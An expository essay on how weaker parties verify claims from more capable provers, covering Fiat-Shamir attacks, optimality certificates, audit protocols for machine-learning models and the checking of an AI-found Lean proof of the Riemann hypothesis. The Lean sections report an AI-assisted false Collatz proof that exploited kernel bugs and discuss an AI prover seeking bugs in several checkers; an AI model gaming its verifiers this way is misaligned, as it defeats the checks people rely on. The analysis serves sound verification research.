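For example, suppose the claim is about the sum of $P+c\,x_1x_2x_3$, where $c$ is a number stated in the claim. The true total is $4+c$. Before choosing $c$, the prover decides to claim a total of 5 and uses the constants 53, 77 and 89 as its three polynomials. These pass the checks on sums, since modulo 101, $53+53$ is 5, $77+77$ is 53 and $89+89$ is 77. Suppose the hash gives the random numbers 5, 11 and 20. At that point $P$ is 94 and the product of the three numbers is 90, so the last check requires $94+90c=89$. The prover solves for $c$ and announces $c=28$. Every check passes, although the true total is 32. If the hash had included $c$, changing $c$ would have changed the random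 numbers.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the same error in software for PLONK, a widely used proof system. The attacker needs one number in the claim that can take any value. An example is the random serial number that a private payment system uses to stop people spending the same money twice. On one blockchain, the error would have let an attacker create unlimited money.

Leaving out the prover's earlier messages is just as dangerous. SnarkJS, software used by nearly 5,400 projects on GitHub, did this for two years, until May 2023. *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, by Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, reports another real verifier that computed only its final random number incorrectly, which was enough to break it.

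All these errors are easy to fix once someone notices them. VRMaaS, for instance, hashes the full public statement and every earlier message before it computes a random number. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026) is a draft of a common specification, so that developers don't have to design this step themselves.

### Proving a false statement

Even a correct implementation relies on a real hash function being as good as a random oracle. Theorists have long known that this assumption can fail. *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm*, by Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai (2003), describes identification schemes that are secure with a live verifier but become insecure signature schemes under the transform, whatever the hash function. In 2019 James Bartusek and colleagues showed that Kilian's protocol can fail in the same way if someone deliberately chooses a PCP that makes it fail.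 Few practitioners worried, because these examples were artificial. The cryptographer Ran Canetti told Quanta that "nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way".

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, found an attack on a protocol that people use in practice. The protocol is based on GKR and proves claims of the form "I have a secret input for which this circuit gives the output $y$". The prover first commits to the secret input. It then hashes together the circuit's digest (a short hash that identifies the circuit), the claimed output $y$ and the commitment to get the first random point $r$. The protocol compares the polynomials for the claimed and real outputs at $r$.

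The attacker designs a circuit that takes a secret input $w$ and does the following:

1. It computes the commitment to $w$.
2. It hashes $w$, the output $(0,0)$ and the commitment, and gets a number $\gamma$.
3. It outputs the two numbers $\gamma$ and $\gamma-1$.

The two outputs always differ by 1, so no input can make both of them 0. The attacker claims that both are 0 and uses the circuit's own digest as $w$. Step 2 then hashes what the protocol hashes, so $\gamma$ equals $r$.

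GKR turns the two real outputs into the polynomial $\gamma-X$, which is 0 at $X=r$. For example, if the hash is 37, the outputs are 37 and 36, and $37-X$ is 0 at 37. The claimed outputs give a polynomial that is 0 everywhere, so the false claim agrees with the truth at the one point where the protocol compares them, and the attacker can do everything else honestly. A live verifier would pick that point with probability one over the field size.

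Such a circuit can exist because the attack supplies the circuit's digest as an input. Writing the digest into the circuit itself would change the circuit, and the digest would no longer match.

The paper's first theorem is that this attack works for every hash function, provided the protocol accepts circuits deep enough to compute the hash and the commitment. The second is that for any circuit and any false output the attacker wants, there is another circuit that gives the same results on every input, but for which the attacker can "prove" the false output. The new circuit ends with a switch that always passes on the true result. The attacker pretends that the switch passed on the false one, and the circuit's other calculations ensure that the real and pretended values agree at the point the verifier checks.

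So testing the program isn't enough reason to rely on such a proof. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) describes a program that marks homework. An altered version would give every student the right mark, but a student with wrong answers could still use it to produce a valid proof that those answers were correct.

### Repairs and disagreements

Before publishing, the researchers told Polyhedra, a company whose proof system Expander was vulnerable. Polyhedra quickly released a patch based on the paper's suggestion to accept only programs too simple to compute the hash function. Khovratovich and colleagues know of no attack that gets around this restriction, but whether it is secure remains an open question.

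It also restricts what people can prove. *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) calls the restriction "highly impractical" because developers want simple hash functions and proofs about complicated programs. Blockchain services also combine many proofs into one by proving that a program checked them all, and that program has to compute the hash.

Arnon and Yogev suggest making the prover solve a puzzle before it can compute each random number. Solving the puzzle takes more work than the circuit can do, so the circuit can't compute the number. The verifier can still check the solution quickly. They prove this secure in a model that allows circuits to query the random oracle, where the ordinary transform fails, but their proof covers only protocols with three messages, and GKR has many more. They also warn that attacks outside their model may exist.

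Kalai says in an interview with Communications of the ACM that she, Ruta Jawale, Dakshita Khurana and Rachel Zhang proved the transform sound under standard assumptions for the original GKR protocol, which has no secret input. But their proof uses a specially constructed hash function rather than one of the fast ones in everyday use.

Experts disagree about how much the attack matters in practice. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds it exciting as theory but doesn't expect it to break real systems. Justin Thaler told Quanta Magazine that in the near term he worries more about implementation bugs. He thinks people are unlikely to choose a program containing the malicious part, because other programs would be more efficient. Canetti considers the attack serious, since programmers often modify code and an attacker could slip something in. Eylon Yogev thinks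 it could easily be used to steal money.

The record so far supports Thaler, since leaving values out of the hash has broken many real systems. But Canetti's worry is reasonable wherever strangers can submit programs, because the second theorem means ordinary testing wouldn't detect the altered program. The danger is much smaller if the verifier writes the program, or chooses it before the prover can influence the choice.

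Work in 2026 has not settled the matter. In *Cryptanalysis of Poseidon-Based Fiat-Shamir Protocols*, Hovhannisyan, Asaturyan and Hovhannisyan (2026) tried to forge proofs that use Poseidon, a hash function popular on blockchains, by solving the verifier's checks and the hash as one system of equations. They got no meaningful forgeries, even with a much weakened version of Poseidon. This is some evidence that the hash has no simple algebraic flaw, but the 2025 attack doesn't need a flaw in the hash. VRMaaS, from November, still treats its hash as a random oracle.

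Kim (2026), in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*, used the proof assistant Isabelle to check central parts of a soundness proof for GKR. AI systems drafted the paper and wrote the Isabelle code under Kim's direction. The paper's error bounds all assume a live verifier who picks random numbers after each message, so they don't cover a proof that someone downloads and checks later.

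## A plan claimed to be the best: certifying optimality and quality

People who consult a more capable system often want a recommendation rather than a yes or no, such as the shortest delivery route or the most accurate medical test. "This plan is the best" combines two claims. The first is that the plan achieves a certain value, which the verifier can usually check by calculating it. The second is that no plan does better, which is harder to check because it covers every possible plan, including those nobody has mentioned.

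### A bound made from the limits

Suppose a workshop makes $x$ batches of paint and $y$ batches of varnish, and part batches are allowed. It earns $3x+2y$ thousand euros, subject to three limits:

- labour: $x+y\le 4$
- drying room: $x+3y\le 6$
- demand for paint: $x\le 3$

Neither amount can be negative. The prover recommends three batches of paint and one of varnish. This plan respects all the limits and earns 11. To show that nothing earns more, the prover tells the verifier to double the labour limit and add the demand limit:

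$$2(x+y)+x\le 2\cdot 4+3,\qquad\text{so}\qquad 3x+2y\le 11.$$

Any plan that respects the limits also satisfies this inequality. One addition has ruled out infinitely many plans.

Problems like this, where the goal and the limits are all linear, are called linear programs. The prover multiplies each limit by a nonnegative number and adds up the results. If each variable's coefficient on the left-hand side of the sum is at least its coefficient in the goal, the right-hand side is an upper bound on the value of every plan. Finding the multipliers that give the lowest bound is another linear program, called the *dual*. By the duality theorem, if a best plan exists, some multipliers give a bound equal to its value, so every true claim that a plan is best has a short certificate.

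The same bound can certify that a plan is close to the best. Three batches of paint and 0.75 of varnish earn 10.5, which is within 5 per cent of the bound of 11. The verifier can conclude that this plan is within 5 per cent of the best even if nobody has found the best plan, so a prover can stop searching once its plan is close enough to its bound.

The multipliers are easy to mistake for an explanation. Another day of labour would leave the best profit at 11, because the drying room is full, even though labour's multiplier of 2 suggests that it would add 2. A different certificate, which multiplies the drying-room limit by 2/3 and the demand limit by 7/3, proves the same bound without using the labour limit. Either certificate is enough to be certain that the plan is the best, but the workshop could not learn from either one that making more varnish would require both more labour and more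 drying space.

### A tour through 85,900 points

Finding the shortest tour through a set of cities is harder, because a tour either uses a road or doesn't, and linear limits alone can't express this. In 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson used duality to prove that a tour through 49 American cities was the shortest, and readers could check their proof by hand. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues also used duality to prove a tour optimal for a far larger problem in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (2009). The larger problem came from chip design at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*.

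The proof begins with an easier problem that allows fractions of a connection and keeps only linear constraints that every tour obeys, such as having two connections at each point. Since every real tour is still allowed, a lower bound for this problem is also a lower bound for real tours. With 18,312 additional constraints, the bound is about 142,381,678. The proposed tour has length 142,382,641, so this bound already proves that it is within 0.0007 per cent of the shortest possible length.

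Closing the remaining gap of 963 units takes two more steps. The checking program first discards every connection that would make a tour at least as long as the proposed one, leaving 265,259 of the 3.7 billion connections. It then divides the remaining tours into cases. Each division separates the tours that cross the boundary of a chosen group of points exactly twice from those that cross it four or more times. For every final case, the certificate contains multipliers that prove a bound above 142,382,640. All lengths are whole numbers, so no tour is shorter than the proposed one.

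The software used to find the multipliers rounds its numbers and can return invalid results, so the checker corrects the multipliers and calculates without rounding errors. The correction weakens the bound slightly. Confirming that 826 unusual limits hold for every tour takes nearly all of the checker's running time. Checking the bounds for the final cases takes only 70 seconds.

### Two hundred terabytes for one more number

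The Pythagorean triples problem, whose 200-terabyte proof was discussed earlier as a candidate for a PCP, also involves a claim of optimality. The task is to divide the numbers from 1 to $n$ into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with $a^2+b^2=c^2$. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that the largest possible $n$ is 7,824. A computer can check a valid division of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. To show that no valid division exists for 7,825, they wrote the problem as a logical formula, split it into a million cases and had a program refute each one and record its steps.

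The full record was too large to share, so they published only a description of how the cases divide. Anyone can use this description to regenerate and check the record.

| | Tour through 85,900 points | Pythagorean triples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the result | over 136 processor-years | about 35,000 processor-hours |
| Published certificate | 32.2 megabytes | 68 gigabytes |
| Checking that nothing is better | 569 processor-hours | about 29,000 processor-hours |

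Checking the tour takes roughly one two-thousandth of the time needed to find it and prove it optimal. For the triples, regenerating and checking the record takes almost as long as solving the problem. A better format might help, but Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016) point out in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* that short proofs that a formula has no solution are unlikely to exist in the worst case.

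To guard against errors in the checking program, they also proved a checker correct in the proof assistant Coq and used it to confirm the 200-terabyte proof. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) then covered the one logical step they had been unable to verify, a simplification of the formula. A reader still has to trust the program that turns the arithmetic problem into a formula, but it has only 19 lines.

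Heule and colleagues call proofs of this kind "a giant heap of random information". They did find part of a reason, though. Every valid division of the first 7,824 numbers puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one group, and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Since

$$5180^2+5865^2=625^2+7800^2=7825^2,$$

the number 7,825 can't join either group. This explains the last step, but not why those four numbers have to be where they are. Heule and colleagues leave open whether a proof that people can read exists at all.

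### When no short bound is known

Even if nobody knows a short proof that no plan is better, an interactive proof may still work. A plan is best if the number of better plans is zero, which the sum-check protocol can prove if a formula describes the plans. The public hashing test for the graph problem can show that a set is large, for example that at least a million designs meet some standard, but only to within a modest factor. For a game with a limited number of moves, IP = PSPACE implies that interactive proofs exist for both parts of the claim that a move is best, such as that it guarantees a draw and that no move guarantees a win. The verifier has to accept a small soundness error, and the prover may need exponential time.

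### Near the best of a class

The verifier can calculate the length of a tour, but the quality of a prediction rule depends on a population that nobody can examine in full. Suppose a company sells a hospital a rule for predicting a disease and says it is wrong for 15 per cent of patients. A GKR proof that the company ran its training program correctly wouldn't help the hospital much, because the training data may have been skewed, and even correct training can produce a poor rule.

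The hospital can check the 15 per cent error rate itself. About 18,000 random patients are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, however complicated the rule is. But the hospital can't tell from this estimate whether another rule of the same kind would be wrong for only 5 per cent.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, introduced *PAC verification* for this problem. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Let $L(h)$ be the share of the population for which rule $h$ is wrong, and $L(\mathcal H)$ the lowest error rate that rules in a class $\mathcal H$ can reach or approach. The verifier wants a rule with

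$$L(h)\le L(\mathcal H)+\varepsilon.$$

With an honest prover, the verifier should, with high probability, obtain a rule that meets this condition. With any other prover, however powerful, it should almost never accept a rule that fails the condition. The verifier and the honest prover must both be efficient, and the verifier should need less data than it would to learn such a rule on its own.

If some rule in the class is known to be perfect, the verifier only has to check that the proposed rule makes few mistakes. Otherwise it needs evidence that $L(\mathcal H)$ is high. For simple classes, the prover can supply a *certificate of loss*, which serves the same purpose as the multipliers in a linear program.

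Suppose the class contains all rules that predict disease when a blood level reaches some cut-off. The prover points out that 10 per cent of patients are ill with a level below 50, and another 10 per cent are healthy with a level of 50 or more. A cut-off of 50 or higher misses all of those ill patients, and a cut-off below 50 misclassifies all of those healthy patients, so every cut-off is wrong for at least 10 per cent of patients. The verifier only has to check the sizes of the two groups.

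This bound isn't always exact. A cut-off of 50 is wrong for 20 per cent, and the certificate doesn't show whether a different cut-off would do better. The protocol therefore guarantees only $L(h)\le 2L(\mathcal H)+\varepsilon$.

Verification takes fewer patients than learning when there are many cut-offs, for example a separate one for each of $d$ types of patient. The prover then sends $d$ certificates of loss, and the verifier checks whether random patients fall into the groups in the claimed proportions. This takes about $\sqrt d$ patients, roughly because false proportions change how often two patients fall into the same group, and such pairs start to appear after about $\sqrt d$ patients. Learning the rule takes about $d$ patients, even if the learner is also allowed twice the lowest error. With 10,000 types, verification takes about 100 patients and learning about 10,000, ignoring constants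 and logarithms. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that PAC verification is closely related to testing proportions in general, at least if the honest prover knows the whole distribution.

A prover can also help when it has better access to the data than the verifier. In another protocol by Goldwasser and colleagues, the prover can look up the right answer for any input, while the verifier only sees answers for random inputs. The verifier asks the prover for the answers it needs and mixes in inputs whose answers it already knows, so that it can catch a prover that lies. This works for a broad class that includes decision trees, if all inputs are equally likely. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives general tools and protocols for further classes.

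A prover can reduce the amount of data the verifier needs only so far. Let $d$ now be the VC dimension of a class of rules, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Mutreja and Shafer (2022) showed in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that the verifier needs at least about $\sqrt d$ samples. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class for which, even with a prover's help, the verifier needs almost as many samples as it would to learn the rule itself.

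### Choosing between two models with one experiment

Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, reduce the amount of data needed far more by using two competing provers, at least one of whom is honest. The verifier has to choose the better of two models. In their example, the models predict how proteins interact, and finding the true answer for a single case takes an expensive laboratory experiment.

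If the models disagree on only one protein in a billion, an ordinary random sample will almost certainly show no difference. The verifier therefore wants a random sample of the disagreements. The provers can find these, but a dishonest prover would choose the ones that favour its model. To prevent this, the verifier first needs to be able to check sums over all $2^d$ possible inputs, such as the number of disagreements:

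1. One prover states the total, and the totals for two halves of the inputs.
2. The other prover points out a half whose total is false, if there is one.
3. They repeat this with that half. After $d$ rounds only one input is left, and the verifier checks its value.

If the total is false, at least one of the halves must be false too, so an honest second prover can follow the error down to a single input. This takes 300 rounds for 300-bit inputs. Unlike sum-check, the method works even if the verifier can only look up values in a sealed device, because the second prover locates the error and the verifier doesn't need a polynomial.

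The verifier can now choose a random position in the list of disagreements and use these sums to check that the provers returned the case at that position. The provers then report the true outcome for each case in the sample. If they disagree about any outcome, the verifier runs the experiment for only one such case, then uses the reports of the prover who was right. With high probability, the chosen model's error rate is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times that of the better model. The sample needs only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases. If some errors are worse than others, the guarantee weakens to a factor of $3+\varepsilon$.

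If both provers tell the same lie, the verifier has no protection. Canetti and colleagues argue that provers with opposing interests would probably keep each other honest, and mention a related protocol already in commercial use. The honest prover may also need about $2^d$ steps. Canetti and colleagues show that no general protocol with this kind of guarantee can avoid exponential time if problems like 3-SAT require it. The October 2026 algorithm for 3-SAT weakens this argument, though it still takes far more than polynomial time. The verifier must also be able to look up the probability of any input, which is possible for a distribution it has specified itself but not for one such as the distribution of next year's patients.

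### Checking a model on one's own data

Interactive protocols require a prover who will answer everyone who wants to check the claim. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* avoids this for learning methods that repeatedly query the data for averages, such as gradient descent. Each query may depend on the answers to earlier ones. Such learning needs more data, because a method that keeps reusing the same data can start to fit chance patterns in it. Answering $k$ queries reliably takes about $\sqrt k$ samples.

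The certificate is the list of questions and answers. A user reruns the method with these answers to confirm that it generates the listed questions and the published model, then checks all the answers on their own fresh data. Because the questions are fixed before this check, the number of samples needed for $k$ questions grows only as about $\log k$. Checking one answer to within five percentage points with 99 per cent confidence takes about 1,060 samples, and checking a million together takes about 3,800.

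If the check succeeds, the model is valid for the user's own population, even if the company trained it on a different one. But an honest certificate is guaranteed to pass only if the two populations are the same, so a hospital with unusual patients might have to reject one. The user also saves no computing time, because rerunning the method takes about as long as the original run, apart from collecting the answers. If the method makes random choices, the certificate relies on the Fiat–Shamir transform and the random oracle model.

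Often the claim is only that a model meets a certain standard, whether or not a better one exists. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study how an auditor can check such a claim with help from the model's owner. If the auditor must detect a gap of $g$ between the claimed and true rates, the owner evaluates about $1/g^2$ outputs and the auditor only about $1/g$.

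Suppose the owner claims that 60 per cent of a chatbot's answers are useful, and the auditor wants to reject the claim if the true figure is 58 per cent or lower. Working alone, the auditor would have to judge about 10,000 answers to keep the chance of a mistake near 2 per cent. Instead, the auditor collects 60,000 random conversations and the owner judges all of them. The auditor requires at least 59.5 per cent to be marked useful, then rechecks 460 judgements at random and rejects the claim if any is wrong. If the true rate is 58 per cent, the rate in the sample is almost certainly below 58.5 per cent. To reach 59.5 per cent, the owner must then falsify at least one judgement in a hundred, and the auditor will find a false one with probability 99 per cent. This check doesn't need the special format that a PCP uses to make errors this common, because the owner can't support the false claim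 without making many false judgements.

Honest people may disagree about whether an answer is useful. Couteau and colleagues have a version that tolerates this, as long as the gap is more than twice the average disagreement. In the example, the owner and the auditor would have to disagree on fewer than one answer in a hundred, which would be hard for human judges to achieve.

The auditor must still collect all the conversations. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can reduce the number of fresh real-world samples below about $1/g^2$, except when the rates are close to 0 or 100 per cent. If a public program generates the test inputs instead, the auditor needs to generate only about $1/g$ of them. The owner can also evaluate one set for many auditors, provided something like a lottery draw selects the set after the model is fixed.

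### The terms of the claim

A certificate of this kind applies only to the measure stated in the claim. For example, the 85,900-point problem rounds every distance up to a whole number. With exact distances, the certificate shows that the tour is within about 0.06 per cent of the shortest, but not that it is the shortest. No bound can show whether length is worth minimising in the first place.

The list of options matters just as much. Suppose the workshop could also make glue, which uses one day of labour per batch, needs no drying and earns 4. Four batches of glue would earn 16. The proof that no plan earns more than 11 would still be correct, because it covers only paint and varnish. A prover who wants the workshop to choose a particular plan can therefore leave out a better option without saying anything false, unless the verifier writes the list of options or checks that it is complete.

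A certificate based on generated test inputs applies to real users only if the distributions of generated and real inputs are close, which the protocols of Couteau and colleagues don't test. If the probability of any event differs by at most one percentage point between the two distributions, then the overall error rate is also off by at most one point. But for a group that makes up 5 per cent of the generated inputs, the general bound guarantees only that the error rate within the group is off by at most 50 points. The certificate also applies only to the model the auditor tested, so the owner needs a new certificate after every update.

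## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A formal proof is also a certificate, because a computer can check every step. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The release was about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which equals $\sum 1/n^s$ wherever that sum converges and extends to every other complex number $s$ except 1. The function is zero at $-2$, $-4$, $-6$ and so on. According to the hypothesis, all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The zeros determine how much the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. Below a trillion, for example, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the estimate is 38,263 too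 high. The hypothesis implies that the error there is at most about 1.1 million.

Alpöge also proved the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the release contains 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge wrote in a four-page note that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later admitted that this figure was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

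One day after the release, the communities around Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They declared "full confidence" that it was correct, although they hadn't read the 17 million lines.

### What the kernel does

In Lean, every object has a type. For example, the number 12 has the type "natural number". Naskręcki (2026) explains in *Introduction to Lean* that a claim is also a type, and that a proof of the claim is an object of that type.

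For example, a proof of "if 4 divides $n$, then $n$ is even" is a function that takes a number and a proof that 4 divides it, and returns a proof that the number is even. If we give it 12 and a proof that 4 divides 12, we get a proof that 12 is even. If we give it 14 and a proof that 7 divides 14, the types don't match and Lean rejects it. Lean checks a proof of any length by confirming that the types of all its parts match in this way.

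The kernel is the part of Lean that does this checking. Sometimes it also has to calculate. In *Introduction to Lean*, the proof of $2+2=4$ is very short because the kernel confirms the equation by evaluating it.

People and AI systems usually write commands called tactics, which construct these proof objects for them. The tactics and the AI don't have to be error-free, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. Relying on the Riemann proof therefore requires trusting the kernel, but not Claude or Alpöge.

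### The four checks

Even a correct kernel can't check whether the code proves the theorem people care about. Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The communities answered yes to all four.

If the formal statement is wrong, even a flawless proof might establish a claim other than the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge used Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully.

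**Does the code compile?** Compiling turns the source code into proof objects and fails if a step doesn't work or a file is missing. This excludes code that only looks like a proof. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and got the same exported file, so the result didn't depend on one person's machine. Compiling proofs of this size can be difficult. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's earlier proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

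**Does it prove that statement?** The code could contain a theorem with the right name but a changed definition of the zeta function, or it could assume the conclusion as a new axiom. To rule this out, the communities wrote a separate "challenge" file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. A program called Comparator then checks that every definition used in the statement is the same in the challenge and the solution, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. According to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, it builds the two separately, each in a sandbox that limits what the code can change. A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* explains that a malicious solution could otherwise alter the challenge file. A second comparison tool gave the same result.

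Lean's kernel might accept an invalid proof if malicious code interfered with the kernel or the proof exploited a bug in it. The communities therefore exported the proof as inert data and gave it to several checkers written in different programming languages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, checked all 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend and found no errors. Rubinstein also confirmed that the theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

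On 22 November a few checks were still running, including, according to Maier's list, the official kernel's run over the full export. That kernel had already accepted every file separately. Three days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a new version that proves the same statements in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran Comparator on it with all the kernels that come with Lean, and after five hours all of them had accepted it.

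### Differences from an interactive proof

The kernel uses no randomness and checks every step, unlike the verifier of an interactive proof or a PCP. If the kernel works correctly and its logic is consistent, it cannot accept a false claim.

The kernel has to read the whole proof, whereas a reader of a PCP could be almost certain after 60 bits. Compiling the original Riemann proof took 21 hours on a powerful cloud computer, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026).

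A Lean proof is also transferable, because the file contains all the evidence. At first, rechecking the Riemann proof required expensive hardware. Jay reports that, if Mathlib is already compiled, the short version compiles in one to two hours on an ordinary machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory.

Repeating the check helps much less than in an interactive proof, where every round uses new coin tosses. A kernel normally gives the same result each time it checks the same file, so if a bug makes it accept a false proof once, it will do so again. Running different kernels helps, but nobody can calculate how much.

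The Lean files contain the entire argument, unlike a zero-knowledge proof. But Maier wrote three days after the release that "nobody, including the author, can explain the proof end to end".

### A false proof that passed two kernels

Four months earlier, Lean's kernel had accepted a false proof about the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd.

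On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" produced with the help of AI. Both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs.

The bug in the official kernel involved definitions of new types. Users can define a type in terms of another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To process such a nested definition, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary one. If the outer type had a parameter that its definition never used, that parameter disappeared from the auxiliary definition, so the kernel never checked it. Someone could put an invalid expression in its place and derive a contradiction. In Lean's logic, every claim follows from a contradiction, including the claim that the Collatz conjecture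 is false.

Nanoda did check that parameter, but the older version had its own bug. When an expression picked out one component of a larger object, that version didn't verify the name of the object's type. The Collatz proof put such an expression in the place that the official kernel overlooked.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix an hour later. A fix for nanoda's bug was already available a week before that report, so users who had updated nanoda would have caught the false proof.

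De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed a different bug in each program. This is reasonable, but two kernels protect less well than multiplying their error rates suggests. If each wrongly accepted one false proof in a thousand, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million. But a prover that searches for weaknesses can look for a proof that exploits bugs in both. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't exclude that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. Kernels can also share a bug. A third one, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author, Mario Carneiro, had copied the design of that part.

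The Collatz proof could exploit the kernel only by sending it a definition directly, bypassing Lean's front end, which would have caught the error. Some people suggested forbidding this, but de Moura rejects the idea because an attacker could still write the compiled files directly, so the kernel has to be safe on its own. According to Maier, some of the Riemann proof's code also skips the usual front-end checks, which leaves the kernels as the only safeguard for that code.

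The developers then searched for more bugs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped them with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, which found several other programming errors in the official kernel. Nanoda caught all of them, and the developers fixed them. The bug hunt led to a second postmortem on 24 August. After that summer, it is hard to say of any particular version of the kernel that it "guarantees absolute correctness", as the Lean website advertises.

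### Kernels proved consistent

De Moura (2026), *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced two new kernels on 15 October, five weeks before the Riemann proof. One, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and has a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, closely supervised by Joachim Breitner of the Lean Focused Research Organization.

The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that we can interpret all the accepted definitions and theorems together as true statements about sets. A contradiction can't be true in any model, so con-leche can never accept one. It would therefore have rejected the Collatz trick without anyone having to anticipate it.

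This result still depends on the set theory being consistent, which most mathematicians take for granted, and on the official kernel having checked the consistency proof correctly. The proof covers the program as written in Lean, but the computer runs a compiled version, and the compiler or the supporting software might contain bugs.

The other new kernel, con-ron, reduces this last risk. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the Rust version follows the same checking algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's compiler are unlikely to have the same bug, so de Moura recommends using both kernels.

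Claude also helped find the Riemann proof, so these two kernels aren't entirely independent of the prover. But nanoda and lean4lean, which have different authors, also accepted the proof.

A false proof that relied on a kernel bug wouldn't normally need 17 million lines, since any statement follows from one short contradiction. More plausibly, an AI could get stuck at a single difficult step and exploit a bug only there. Every kernel, including those with a consistency proof, would have to wrongly accept that step, and some form of it would have to remain after the whole proof was rewritten in 76,000 lines. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran many of the checks, told Scientific American that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero", as Maier reports. His estimate is a judgement and can't be calculated like a soundness error, but the evidence supports it.

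### Whether this is what a proof is for

Some philosophers and mathematicians accept the result of the checks but question its value. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. For most of history, proving a theorem required grasping the ideas that make it true, which other mathematicians could then learn and build on. A proof also gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because they can in principle check it themselves.

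De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. The standard explanation of why they are still convincing is that someone could turn them into formal proofs. This makes formal proof the ideal, and De Toffoli and Duede want mathematicians to reconsider that ideal now that AI can produce formal proofs nobody understands.

But requiring proofs to be intelligible would exclude some that mathematicians already accept, such as Fallis's example of trial division. "Empty" is also too strong, because thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those that assume nothing else unproved are now theorems. One example is Robin's inequality, which states that the divisors of any whole number $n>5040$ add up to less than $e^\gamma n\log\log n$, where $\gamma\approx0.577$. Volunteers didn't need to understand why the hypothesis is true to derive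 the inequality from it. They combined the new proof with an existing formal proof that the two statements are equivalent, and the result passed Comparator.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, raises a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He was writing about OpenAI's October manuscripts, a week before the Riemann proof. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he *knows* a result until he has studied it and convinced himself.

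In Friedman's view, mathematicians learn by trying to refute a claim. He uses David Bessis's example that a straight line can't cross a circle at more than two points. Anyone who tries to picture a third crossing soon sees why there can't be one. Lean automates the sceptic's part, but the person who receives the certificate hasn't tried to refute the claim themselves.

Friedman is right about most people who believe the Riemann proof, since they have only read that others checked it. Someone who reruns the checks relies much less on testimony, but must still trust software that few people have examined. But mathematicians rely on one another for most theorems outside their own field, as De Toffoli and Duede also note. The authority behind the Riemann proof is unusually easy to test, because anyone who doubts it can write a new checker and run it on the same file.

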